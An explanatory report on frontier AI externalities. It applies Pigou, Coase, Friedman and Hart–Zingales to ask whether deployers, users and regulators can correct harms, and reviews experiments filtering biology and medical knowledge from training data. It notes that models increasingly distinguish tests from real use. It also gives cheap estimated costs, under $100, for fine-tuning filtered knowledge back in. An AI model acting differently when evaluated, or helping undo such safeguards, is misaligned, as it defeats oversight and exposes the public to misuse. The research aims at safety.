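# Externalities of frontier AI development and whether downstream actors can correct them

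## What is an externality, and who is downstream of an AI developer?

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the standard example. The owner and the customers agree on a price for the goods, but neighbours who had no part in the agreement pay for the extra washing. Economists have used the idea since the 1920s to think about pollution and congestion, and it is now a common way to describe the risks that advanced AI creates for the public. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) opened their case for government oversight in *Frontier AI Regulation* with the need to keep innovation from "imposing excessive negative externalities on society".

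A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced existing systems. Anderljung and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for models that could threaten public safety. The developer, the company that trains the model, is seldom the last party able to do something about a harm. Other firms build products on the model, people use those products, regulators watch, and the people at risk can take precautions. Some therefore hold that a developer may concentrate on capability and profit and leave others to deal with the damage. Judging that view requires some economics and a rough understanding of how a model gets from training to the public.

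### Costs that the price leaves out

In *The Economics of Welfare*, the English economist Pigou described a person A who performs a paid service for B and, in doing so, also helps or harms other people. A cannot charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them. His examples of benefits include a lighthouse that guides ships that pay no toll, and basic research that leads to discoveries whose value goes to the general public. His examples of harms include a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the farm next door. When people don't have to pay for the harm they cause, the private return on the activity is higher than the return to society, so self-interested people do too much of it.

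Suppose a developer will earn $10m by releasing a model. Users will get $5m of benefit beyond what they pay. Outsiders, meaning people who are affected without being the developer, a deployer or a user, will suffer $20m of damage. For society as a whole the release comes to

$$10 + 5 - 20 = -5 \text{ (million dollars)}.$$

The developer compares $10m with nothing and releases. It need not be malicious or even mistaken, because the $20m of damage never enters its accounts. If the damage were $12m instead, the release would still impose a large externality, but society would come out $3m ahead. An external harm therefore means that the person deciding has left something out of the calculation, but it doesn't prove that the activity should stop.

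People often use the word for losses of other kinds. A firm that buys an AI coding assistant, knowing that such tools sometimes write faulty code, has accepted a risk, and it can demand a lower price or walk away. Its own losses are part of the deal. (The losses of its customers, if the faulty code leaks their data, may well be external.)

Unforeseen harm is a different problem. The developer in the example knows about the $20m and releases anyway, so better forecasting would not change its decision. A developer that misjudges what its model will do may hurt itself as much as anyone else, and the obvious remedy is research and testing. The two problems are easy to confuse when the harm is a global catastrophe, because the developer's own staff would be among the victims. I think even a well-informed developer could still have an incentive to run that risk, because it keeps all of its profit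 and bears only its own share of the loss, so most of the risk is still external.

Economists call losses that come purely from changed prices pecuniary externalities. In Pigou's day, some people argued that railways should compensate canals and that towns should hold back electric lighting to protect their gas works. Pigou answered that whatever the old producers lose through a lower price, their customers gain. Likewise, when a translator's rates fall because clients can now use a model, the clients save what the translator loses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Much of that loss is probably pecuniary. It still matters, because the gain goes to different people, and gains and losses do not cancel neatly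 where markets have gaps (few people can insure themselves against the decline of their trade). But a pecuniary loss transfers wealth rather than destroying it as smoke does, so adding it to the $20m would overstate the damage.

### Charging for the harm, or bargaining over it

Pigou proposed that the state tax activities with uncharged harms and subsidise those with unpaid benefits. He pointed to the special taxes on alcohol and to the British duty on petrol, which paid for the roads that motorists wore out. Later economists made the rule exact by setting the charge equal to the harm. A charge of $20m turns the developer's $10m gain into a $10m loss, so the developer holds the model back. If the damage were only $8m, the developer would pay the charge, release the model and keep $2m. The method is attractive because the authority only has to measure the harm, and the developer then makes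 the decision while bearing the full cost. Even in theory, though, the charge can block a release that society should want. This would happen at $12m of damage, unless the developer could raise its price and collect part of the users' $5m.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that this approach starts from the wrong question. He saw harm as reciprocal, since sparing the neighbours hurts the factory. When a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door, the choice was between more sweets and more doctoring. If the two sides can bargain at no cost, they will reach the more valuable outcome whichever of them the law favours. Coase gave the example of a rancher whose third steer would trample $3 of a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, and he forgoes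 that money by keeping it. Similarly, in the AI example, if the developer is not liable, outsiders would pay up to $20m to stop a release worth $15m to the developer and users together, so the two sides can agree on a price for not releasing the model. If the developer is liable, outsiders would have to be compensated $20m, which is more than the release is worth to the developer and users. The model stays unreleased in both cases, and only the distribution of money differs.

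Because harm is reciprocal, the victim may be the one who can avoid it most cheaply, which matters a good deal for AI. Coase imagined smoke that does $100 of damage a year. A device costing $90 would prevent it, and a $100 tax would persuade the factory to install one. But the neighbours could move or take precautions for $40, so the tax wastes $50. If the outsiders in the AI example could protect themselves completely for $4m, the best outcome would be release plus protection, worth 10 + 5 − 4 = $11m, and a charge fixed at $20m would prevent it. Anyone who wants to leave AI harms to people downstream is relying on a calculation like this, whether or not they put it in figures.

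Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because people have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. He accepted that government rules might do better where smoke affects a large population. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, added that costless bargaining would also require perfect knowledge and a way to exclude people who benefit without paying. Since real bargaining doesn't meet these conditions, they proposed putting the cost of an accident or of pollution on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily induce the cheapest avoider to act.

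This cheapest-avoider idea settles who should bear the cost if efficiency is the only aim, but Calabresi and Melamed were clear that a society also cares how wealth is distributed. An outsider who spends $4m on protection has acted efficiently but is still $4m poorer because of someone else's product. The law could require the developer to pay for the protection that the outsider puts in place.

### How a model reaches the world

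*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard et al., 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Chip makers and cloud companies are upstream of the developer. The "chain" is really a network, since an organisation can hold several positions in it. OpenAI, for example, runs a research lab, supplies models to other firms and operates its own chatbot.

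For harms, a slightly wider sense of "downstream" is useful, one that takes in everybody who can act after the developer has made its decision. That gives four kinds of actor. A deployer adapts the model or builds a product on it. A user puts the product to work. A person at risk may have no dealings with any of them, like the patient whose hospital goes offline after a criminal has used a model to write malware. A regulator can set rules for the rest. (The labels vary. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for what most people would call a professional user.)

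The developer first collects and filters data, then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. If a harm starts at this stage, for example because the data included dangerous knowledge, the developer can address it by filtering the data. A government could in principle also intervene, through rules on data or on access to computing power. Deployers, users and the people at risk have nothing to act on yet, and they usually cannot find out what the data contained.

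Later training shapes how the model behaves. Staff show it examples of good answers, or reward some outputs and penalise others, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. At this point the developer has the best view of the model that anyone will get, but it is incomplete, because results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to examine models as well. If a developer gives these experts access, they see only what it chooses to show them, unless the law entitles them to more.

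The developer may then use a finished model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. During that use, no deployers or customers are there to notice a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out these internal systems as particularly opaque to outsiders, so the developer's own staff are the only people sure to be able to act.

For a public release, the developer usually surrounds the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it browse the web or run programs. Many developers keep the model on computers they control and offer access through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. Others release an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters,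 or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. This gives people downstream much more power over the model, and researchers and smaller firms benefit greatly, partly because they can study its internals. But the developer loses its means of correcting a mistake because it cannot recall the weights, users can strip out safeguards more easily, and much of the use is unmonitored.

Deployers come next, sometimes several of them, in sequence or side by side. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer, yet they customise the model for the settings in which harm occurs. A deployer can restrict what its product does or decline to sell it for some purposes, but it often cannot examine the underlying model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) analyses the case of a firm that must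 explain each of its product's predictions. Because the firm cannot probe the upstream model as it would its own, it has to build its explanation from those its suppliers give, and the result becomes less reliable with each link in the supply chain.

Users know best what they are using the system for and what would go wrong if it failed. They can check its output or stop using it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why users may still miss a risk: suppliers keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created the risk, and some risks appear only when components from different suppliers interact. Agents are systems that choose and carry out their own steps toward a goal. They weaken the user's position further, because the user sets the goal but may not learn of the steps until afterwards.

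The person furthest downstream is the one Reed and colleagues call the recipient, who experiences the effects of a system they had no part in producing. A rejected loan applicant, for example, sees the decision but may not know that a model made it. Recipients can take general precautions or complain, but they often cannot tell which developer's model was involved, which makes it hard even to begin the bargaining Coase described.

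Regulators can intervene at any stage where the law gives them authority, and can compel disclosures that no customer could get. It is less certain that they can make good use of what they learn. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its recommendations on the assumptions that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to devise new safety practices but have incentives that are not aligned with the public interest. The paper presents these as assumptions, which are open to challenge.

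In Coase's example of a smoking chimney, the neighbours could see where the harm came from. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would let people isolate a failure and correct it easily, so a deployer or a victim with every reason to act may not find the part that needs fixing. Particular harms may still have cheap downstream remedies, and where they do, making the developer avoid the harm instead could cost more than it saves. Whether a developer's harm can be left to downstream actors depends largely on whether they can remove it without losing the benefit that came with it, and on whether the law can assign them the work and make the developer pay for it.

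## What is the separability assumption, and when does it hold?

In a 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the idea that a company can pursue profit while others deal with the damage. Economists have since worked out when this defence succeeds, and the main condition is that somebody outside the company can reverse what the company did.

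### Friedman's division of labour

In *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive works for the shareholders, who usually want him to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". If he spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies, he is spending other people's money: the shareholders' if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages drop. Friedman wrote that they all "could separately spend their own money" on the cause. The executive makes a difference only if he spends their money differently than they would have, which Friedman compared to levying a tax and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds.

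Friedman also had practical doubts, because an executive who is good at making and selling a product has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation, for example, and the shareholders may dismiss him for trying. He thought taxing and spending for purposes such as pollution control was the government's job, because elections and courts keep the government in check. When some people said the problems were too urgent to wait for politics, he replied that they had failed to persuade a majority and wanted to get their way undemocratically.

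Friedman thought a company had to compete openly, without deception or fraud, and that an owner who ran his own business could spend his own money on any cause he chose. In *Milton Friedman 50 Years Later*, a collection edited by Zingales, Kasperkevic and Schechter (2020), the finance professor Luigi Zingales restated Friedman's argument as a theorem with three conditions. The company must face enough competition that it can set neither its prices nor the rules it works under. There must be no externalities, or the government must correct them perfectly. Contracts must cover every contingency at no cost. Zingales thought nobody could seriously believe in a world without externalities, so the second condition depends on how well governments correct them.

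### A project that reverses the company's

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accepted that a company should serve its shareholders but denied that shareholders want only money. Many people pay extra for an electric car or fair-trade coffee, and they may well want similar restraint from a company they own. Friedman could answer that these people should take their dividends and do good with them directly. Hart and Zingales pointed out that this works only if shareholders can use their dividends to fund a project that reverses what the company did, on a scale that matches it. It is hard to see what that project would be when the company drills for oil.

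Charity meets the condition because a dollar does the same good whether the company or a shareholder gives it. The company can pay out its profit and leave the giving to others without any loss. Hart and Zingales contrasted this with Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind that gunmen have used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about the killings could donate their share of the profit to gun-control campaigns, but a donation does not bring back magazines already sold. The profit and the danger come from the same sale, and not making the sale may well be the cheaper way to prevent the harm.

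Zingales later called Friedman's result a "knife-edge case", which holds only when the company is no better placed than its shareholders to pursue the social aim. *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), which he wrote with Hart, describes cases where the company is better placed, often for technical reasons. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have incinerated the toxic substance PFOA but released it into the Ohio River instead, and its shareholders had no easy way to undo that. Costco raises chickens with antibiotics, which contributes to drug resistance, and it is unclear how an individual could offset this.

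Market power can have the same effect. A company that controls the supply of a drug influences how many people get it. Outsiders who disagreed with the company could in principle buy up or subsidise the pills, but each would prefer the others to pay. Hart and Zingales also mentioned political pressure. The firm Angie's List cancelled a $40 million expansion in Indianapolis to protest a religious freedom law that opponents considered hostile to LGBT people, and the protest led to an amendment. The same number of people acting separately would have had less influence.

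Hart and Zingales qualified even the case of charity. A person who gives to save a starving child ignores the value other people place on the child's survival, so people acting alone give too little. If a company's shareholders voted to donate, all of them would have to contribute. But a founder could get much the same result by setting up a separate foundation, so they were content to keep purely charitable gifts off the ballot.

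AI can produce both separable and inseparable harms. If a chatbot gives out a private person's telephone number as a bank's helpline, any deployer can block that number without making its product worse. A model's skill at finding security flaws is a harder case, because it helps both engineers who repair the flaws and thieves who exploit them. If nobody downstream can prevent the harmful use without losing the useful one, the developer is in Walmart's position. How often that happens depends on how models acquire their abilities.

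Friedman's argument can also rely on the government to correct harms that individuals can't reverse. Hart and Zingales had little confidence in the political process, and they added that some duties, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into a regulation. In the United States, the Supreme Court has also put some matters largely out of legislators' reach, including gun ownership and corporate political spending. Hart and Zingales concluded that Friedman is right if either harm and profit are separable or the government corrects the harm perfectly. A case against him must therefore show both that the harm is inseparable from profit and that the government doesn't fully correct it.

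### A clean choice and a dirty one

Hart and Zingales made the argument precise with a small model. A company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one. Each yields a profit π, and the dirty one also does damage $d$, measured in money, to people who are not shareholders. Social surplus is profit minus damage.

| Action | Profit | Damage | Social surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | π_clean | 0 | π_clean |
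| Dirty | π_dirty | $d$ | π_dirty − $d$ |

The interesting case is the one where the dirty action is more profitable but the clean one is better for society. Suppose that the shareholders vote. A shareholder who owns a fraction α of the company cares about her own money and, to some extent, about social surplus. The weight she puts on social surplus is λ, which lies between 0 (entirely selfish) and 1. She values the dirty action at

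$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\pi_{dirty} + \lambda\,\alpha\,(\pi_{dirty}-d) = \alpha\,(\pi_{dirty}-\lambda d)$$

and the clean one at $\alpha\,\pi_{clean}$. The size of her stake cancels out, so she votes for clean if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{dirty}-\pi_{clean}}{d}.$$

In Hart and Zingales's example, the clean action earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage. Social surplus is $100 for clean and $90 for dirty. A shareholder would vote for the clean action only if she counts a stranger's loss at (150 − 100)/60, or 5/6, of her own or more. If she counts it at 4/5, she would vote for the dirty action, even though it leaves society $10 worse off.

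That threshold depends heavily on how one models conscience. In 2017 Hart and Zingales assumed that a shareholder feels responsible for the damage only in proportion to her stake. By 2022 they had her weigh the whole effect on everyone else. With the same figures and 100 equal shareholders, each shareholder in the later version loses 50 cents if the firm chooses clean, while everyone else gains a net 60 − 49.50 = $10.50. She votes for clean if her λ is above 1/21. The social surplus is the same in both versions, so the dirty action can be a mistake for society however the shareholders feel about the damage.

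Separable harm appears in the model as a special case:

$$\pi_{clean} = \pi_{dirty} - d.$$

With a dirty profit of $150 and damage of $60, the clean profit would now be $90. By choosing clean, the company gives up $60 to do $60 worth of good, just as it would by donating $60 to an environmental charity. If it paid out the full $150 instead, the shareholders could donate the $60 themselves with the same result. Social surplus is $90 either way. The voting threshold rises to 60/60 = 1, so a shareholder who cares about strangers as much as herself is indifferent, and anyone who cares about them less votes for dirty. Friedman's advice to maximise profit is then correct.

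But the equation only describes what the company must give up to prevent the harm, and has no term for what anyone else could do. Suppose a refinery would have to forgo $60 to prevent $60 of damage that nobody could clean up afterwards. The equation holds, and society loses nothing overall if the refinery maximises profit, but only because prevention costs as much as it saves. In the charity example, outsiders can do the same good for the same money, but that doesn't follow from the equation. Judging whether a harm can be left to people downstream requires a separate estimate of what it would cost them to correct it.

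### When is correction cheaper than avoidance?

Hart and Zingales do not include such a figure, and the extension that follows is not theirs or any other source's. It adds one quantity to their table. Let $k$ be the correction cost, meaning what people downstream would have to spend to undo the damage completely while keeping the benefit. If the company takes the dirty action and others then correct it, society gets π_dirty − $k$. This beats the clean action only if

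$$k < \pi_{dirty}-\pi_{clean}.$$

The right-hand side is the avoidance cost, the profit that the company would give up by not creating the harm. In the example it is 150 − 100 = 50. The same figures, in millions of dollars, could describe an AI developer deciding whether to train a model in a safer but less profitable way. For simplicity, we assume that users' benefits beyond what they pay are the same either way.

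| Correction cost $k$ | Clean | Dirty, left alone | Dirty, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $100m | $90m | $130m |
| $55m | $100m | $90m | $95m |
| $70m | $100m | $90m | $80m |

If correction costs $20m, the developer's critics are wrong to insist on the clean action. Society gets $130m when the developer takes the profit and others repair the damage, which is $30m more than it gets if the developer avoids the harm. The same reasoning applies to Coase's example of a smoky factory, where the neighbours could protect themselves for less than the price of the factory's smoke-prevention device.

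If correction costs $55m, it is worth making once the damage exists, because it removes $60m of harm. An observer who saw this happen might conclude that the division of labour was working, but society ends up with $95m when it could have had $100m. A correction can therefore be worth making after release even if it was a mistake to rely on it beforehand. If correction costs $70m, it costs more than the harm, so people should put up with the damage once it exists, though the clean action would have been better still.

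The standard in much of the argument over Friedman is stricter than this. Hart and Zingales wrote in 2017 of harms that individuals cannot "costlessly" undo. Replying to a critic in Chicago Booth's *Where Friedman was wrong*, they instead emphasized that undoing pollution is more expensive than curbing it in the first place. Correction at $20m fails the first standard because it is far from free, but meets the second because it is still the best course. Opponents of downstream correction therefore need to show more than that it costs something. Its defenders need to show that it costs less than avoidance, not just that a remedy exists.

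Most remedies are also incomplete. If people downstream spend an amount $c$ and remove a share $s$ of the damage, the harm that remains belongs in the correction cost as well:

$$k = c + (1-s)\,d.$$

Suppose a filter costs $15m and stops three-quarters of the damage. The remaining harm is $15m, so $k$ is $30m and correction is much better than avoidance. If the same filter stops only two-fifths of the damage, $36m of harm remains, $k$ is $51m, and avoidance is slightly better. The two options break even when the filter stops about 42% of the damage. Delay also raises $k$, because harm that occurs before the filter is ready remains.

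The figure has to cover everybody who does the correcting. If 18 deployers each spend $3m on much the same safeguard, each may regard its own bill as small, but the total is $54m, more than the developer would have given up to make the safeguard unnecessary. A low $k$ also doesn't mean anyone will act. Suppose 1,000 outsiders each stand to lose $60,000, and one $20m repair would protect them all. As a group they should pay for it, because they stand to lose $60m, but none of them would spend $20m alone to save $60,000, and each has a reason to wait for the others. Hart and Zingales made this point about DuPont's plastic waste. A coalition of citizens could in principle pay the company to produce less of it, but people would rather let somebody else pay.

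Calabresi and Melamed recognised that efficiency does not determine who should pay for the correction. With $k$ at $20m, society gets $130m whoever pays, but if outsiders pay, they are $20m worse off than under the clean action while the developer is $50m better off. Economists sometimes judge a change by whether the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, a test Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Here the developer could easily do so, but the test doesn't require it to. Friedman objected to executives spending other people's money without their consent, and outsiders who have to buy protection from a product they never wanted could make a similar objection.

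Who pays for the correction also affects which action the developer takes. A developer that bears none of the correction cost chooses the dirty action whether $k$ is $20m, $55m or $70m, so it has no reason to find out which figure is right.

### An older meaning of the word

Economists were already using "separable" for something else. In 1962 Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston studied pairs of firms that harm each other, and they called a harm separable if it leaves the victim's marginal cost unchanged. (Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit.) "Cost-separable" will do as a name for this sense. If the victim produces $q$ units and suffers a level of harm $e$, its total cost has the form

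$$C(q,e) = f(q) + g(e).$$

The harm adds to the bill, but not to the cost of the next unit.

Suppose each unit of smoke from a factory costs a nearby laundry $20 a day in extra window cleaning, however many shirts the laundry washes. The harm is cost-separable, and a corrective tax is easy to set at $20 per unit of smoke. Now suppose the smoke dirties the shirts instead, and each unit adds ten cents to the cost of washing each shirt. At 200 shirts a day, a unit of smoke does $20 of damage, so the authority sets the tax at $20. The factory cuts its smoke, and the laundry becomes more profitable and expands to 300 shirts a day. A unit of smoke now does $30 of damage, so the tax is too low. To set the right tax, the authority has to predict how the laundry will respond, or how both firms will respond to each other if the laundry also harms the factory.

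Several writers therefore regarded cost-separable harms as well-behaved. *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium*, a 1974 working paper, lists some of the results. Davis and Whinston had found that bargaining between the firms has a certain kind of equilibrium only if the harms are separable. Others had found that corrective taxes are particularly simple to calculate when harms are separable, and that certain liability rules lead to efficient outcomes only in that case.

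Montgomery (1976), in *Separability and vanishing externalities*, argued that even this was too optimistic, because the assumptions needed to make taxes and bargaining work properly rule out externalities in any observable situation. The reason is clearer in *Competitive Equilibrium with Separable Externalities* (1975), another working paper, which starts from the fact that a firm will eventually close down rather than make a loss.

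If the laundry earns $100 a day before paying for window cleaning, it can pay to clean up after up to five units of smoke at $20 each. Over that range, it washes as many shirts as it would in clean air. At six units it closes, and output falls to zero. More smoke then does it no further damage, so an official who measured the damage from one more unit would set the tax at zero. The usual methods for finding the right tax assume that costs and output change smoothly. A cost that a firm bears in full at any level of output but escapes by closing breaks that assumption. Restoring smoothness would require reducing that cost to zero, which would leave no externality to tax. The economist William Baumol expressed a similar doubt in the title of a 1976 paper, *It Takes Two to Tango, or Sind "Separable Externalities" Überhaupt Möglich?*, whose German half means "are separable externalities possible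 at all?"

Cost-separability concerns how a harm affects the victim's costs, while Hart and Zingales asked whether anyone can reverse the harm. Smoke that spoils every shirt is not cost-separable, but people downstream could still correct it if a cheap air filter removed it completely. Montgomery's objection therefore doesn't undermine the comparison between the correction cost $k$ and the avoidance cost, but it does matter for measuring $k$. Suppose that AI makes break-ins so easy that every online shop needs a security service at a flat $20,000 a year. The cost of each additional sale hardly changes, and large shops pay and carry on, but some of the smallest close. An estimate of $k$ that only added up the security bills would omit the losses from those closures.

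### Objections to Hart and Zingales

Much of the published criticism concerns Hart and Zingales's recommendation that companies pursue their shareholders' overall welfare and hold votes to find out what shareholders want. A critic writing on ProMarket, a blog connected with the University of Chicago's business school, accepted the idea in the abstract but worried about abuse. The critic argued that profit is easy to monitor, whereas a manager allowed to pursue "welfare" can spend company money on a pet cause. Well-organised special interests may win the votes, and if 51% of shareholders divert resources to a cause the other 49% oppose, the majority has in effect taken the minority's money.

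These are good reasons to be careful about shareholder votes. But the critic is mostly concerned with companies that spend money on causes, and Hart and Zingales agreed with Friedman about ordinary charitable giving. Where the harm is part of the business, they replied in 2022 that no outcome is neutral, because a majority that votes to keep polluting burdens the shareholders who object. They also conceded that where shareholders' values differ widely enough, maximising market value might be the best workable aim. A company may therefore have to ignore an inseparable harm because its owners can't agree about it, but that doesn't provide the missing reverse project, and the harm will be just as hard for others to undo.

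In the collection that Zingales and colleagues edited, Steven Kaplan, another Chicago economist, objected that models like theirs ignore investment and understate competition. A company that sacrifices profit invests less and falls behind rivals that don't. The 2017 paper does discuss competition, but its basic example is a single choice with fixed profits, so the criticism partly applies there. Suppose the clean action also costs the developer $8m in later profit because it has less to invest. The avoidance cost rises from $50m to $58m, and the clean action is now worth $92m. A correction costing $55m leaves society with $95m, so it becomes the better choice. If Kaplan is right, downstream correction looks more attractive than the simple model suggests. However, some of the profit that a restrained company loses will go to its rivals, and that part is not a loss to society.

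Hart and Zingales suggested that directors could ask investors whether they would give up some return to avoid selling tobacco to children. The business ethicist Mejia (2021) objected that an executive may not do on the shareholders' behalf what it would be wrong for the shareholders to do themselves, so no vote could authorise the sale. He would let shareholders decide an issue only when reasonable people disagree about it, as they do about abortion, and it is inseparable from the company's business. *Maximizing shareholder welfare* (Mejia and Bonaldi, 2025) expanded this ethical criticism into a journal article.

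Mejia's objection also limits what a comparison of costs can justify. Even if somebody can remove the harm cheaply, for $20m, the developer may not have been entitled to cause it. The objection also exposes a weakness in the model as a guide to harms to outsiders, because the $60m of damage affects the vote only through the shareholders' λ. If every shareholder had a λ of one half, they would vote unanimously for the dirty action in the 2017 version, and the people who suffered the damage would have no vote.

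## Do capability and danger come from the same training?

If a developer could train a model with all the useful abilities and none of the dangerous ones, it would not have to choose between profit and safety. Pretraining alone doesn't separate the two, because a model learns to predict whatever text the developer feeds it. A collection that includes chemistry lectures, security manuals and virology papers will teach it something of each. Researchers have tried to prevent models from learning the dangerous abilities, or to remove them afterwards. How well this works depends on whether the danger lies in knowledge (facts about pathogens), skill (finding flaws in software) or disposition (a tendency to deceive, or to pursue a task recklessly).

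A danger is "separable in training" if the developer can leave it out without losing the model's other capabilities. This differs from a separable harm, which someone other than the developer can undo later. A danger can be easy for the developer to leave out but almost impossible for anyone downstream to remove.

### Dangerous knowledge

The simplest way to keep a model ignorant of something is to remove it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to lack knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology.

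The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and let through about nine documents in ten because they contained too few. A small language model then classified the rest. This second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The share would probably be lower for a larger model, since the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also increases with the size of the model. A cruder version skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase.

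The filtered models scored at chance when rating each answer on its own, and somewhat better when the options appeared side by side, where the wording can give clues. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the unedited test. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a competing safeguard. The Wikipedia result matters for deployers because they often fine-tune models for their own purposes and may disable a safeguard by accident.

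Filtering gives no protection when the prompt contains the knowledge that was filtered out. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. This is a large gap, because many current systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the passage could also read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a system that can read hundreds of papers and apply them to the user's problem.

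Discarding whole documents is also crude, because a dangerous sentence may sit in an otherwise useful paper. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology, its close neighbour, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect as a slowdown:

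$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation spent on the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

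Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and made the model worse at the unwanted subject while it was still learning everything else. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They measured durability by how many tokens of medical text it took to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At 1.03 billion parameters it took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. At 113 million parameters the ratio was only three. The damage to neighbouring knowledge was modest. The model's loss, a measure of how little probability it gives the right answer, rose by 4.09 on medical questions but by only 0.59 on biology questions, where filtering alone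 raised it by 0.44.

However, even twenty times as much data is small compared with pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion tokens for the largest model. The 2.09 million tokens that undid the suppression are about one ten-thousandth of that.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of undoing a filter in dollars. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids rather than words, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Between the smallest and largest models, predictions about viral mutations improved 36% as much with filtering as without it, while predictions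 about mutations in other proteins improved 99% as much. The filter was therefore selective, though most of its effect was on one family of viruses, the retroviruses.

Restoring the lost performance in the largest model cost about $80 in computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, even though it lasted more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards. Their estimate assumes that the person already has suitable data and knows how to use it, which they acknowledged isn't true of everyone. Almost anyone could afford the computing, so the main obstacle is a lack of data and expertise. Filtering should stop a casual user who downloads a model and asks it questions, but it would do much less to stop a competent group with its own biologists.

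| Experiment | Largest model | What the filter removed | Effort to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Biology with hostile uses | Up to 10,000 steps; under $100 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 10 times that of a leading method applied after training |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | About $80 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine, with active suppression | 2.09 million tokens |

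Frontier models are far larger than those in the table. Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), about 400 times as many as the largest model there. The trend with size is partly encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that filtering removes more as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues found the same, and also that larger models take more resources to restore. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, the number of tokens needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly with size, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, although each token takes more compute to process in a larger model.

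A frontier model may also be able to work out what a filter withheld, because it reasons much better than a small model from the general biology that remains. Experiments on small models can't rule this out, since those models were too weak to make such inferences. There is also little evidence from commercial models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed ten of the most downloaded open models from 2025 and found that six had some documentation of safety-related data curation, in a few cases only one to three sentences. It found no mention of training designed to resist tampering.

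### Dangerous skill

Facts about a pathogen appear in particular documents, which a filter can find, but the ability to break into a computer draws on much of what a model knows about programming. Defenders need this ability too, and they often have to show that a flaw can be exploited before anyone treats fixing it as urgent.

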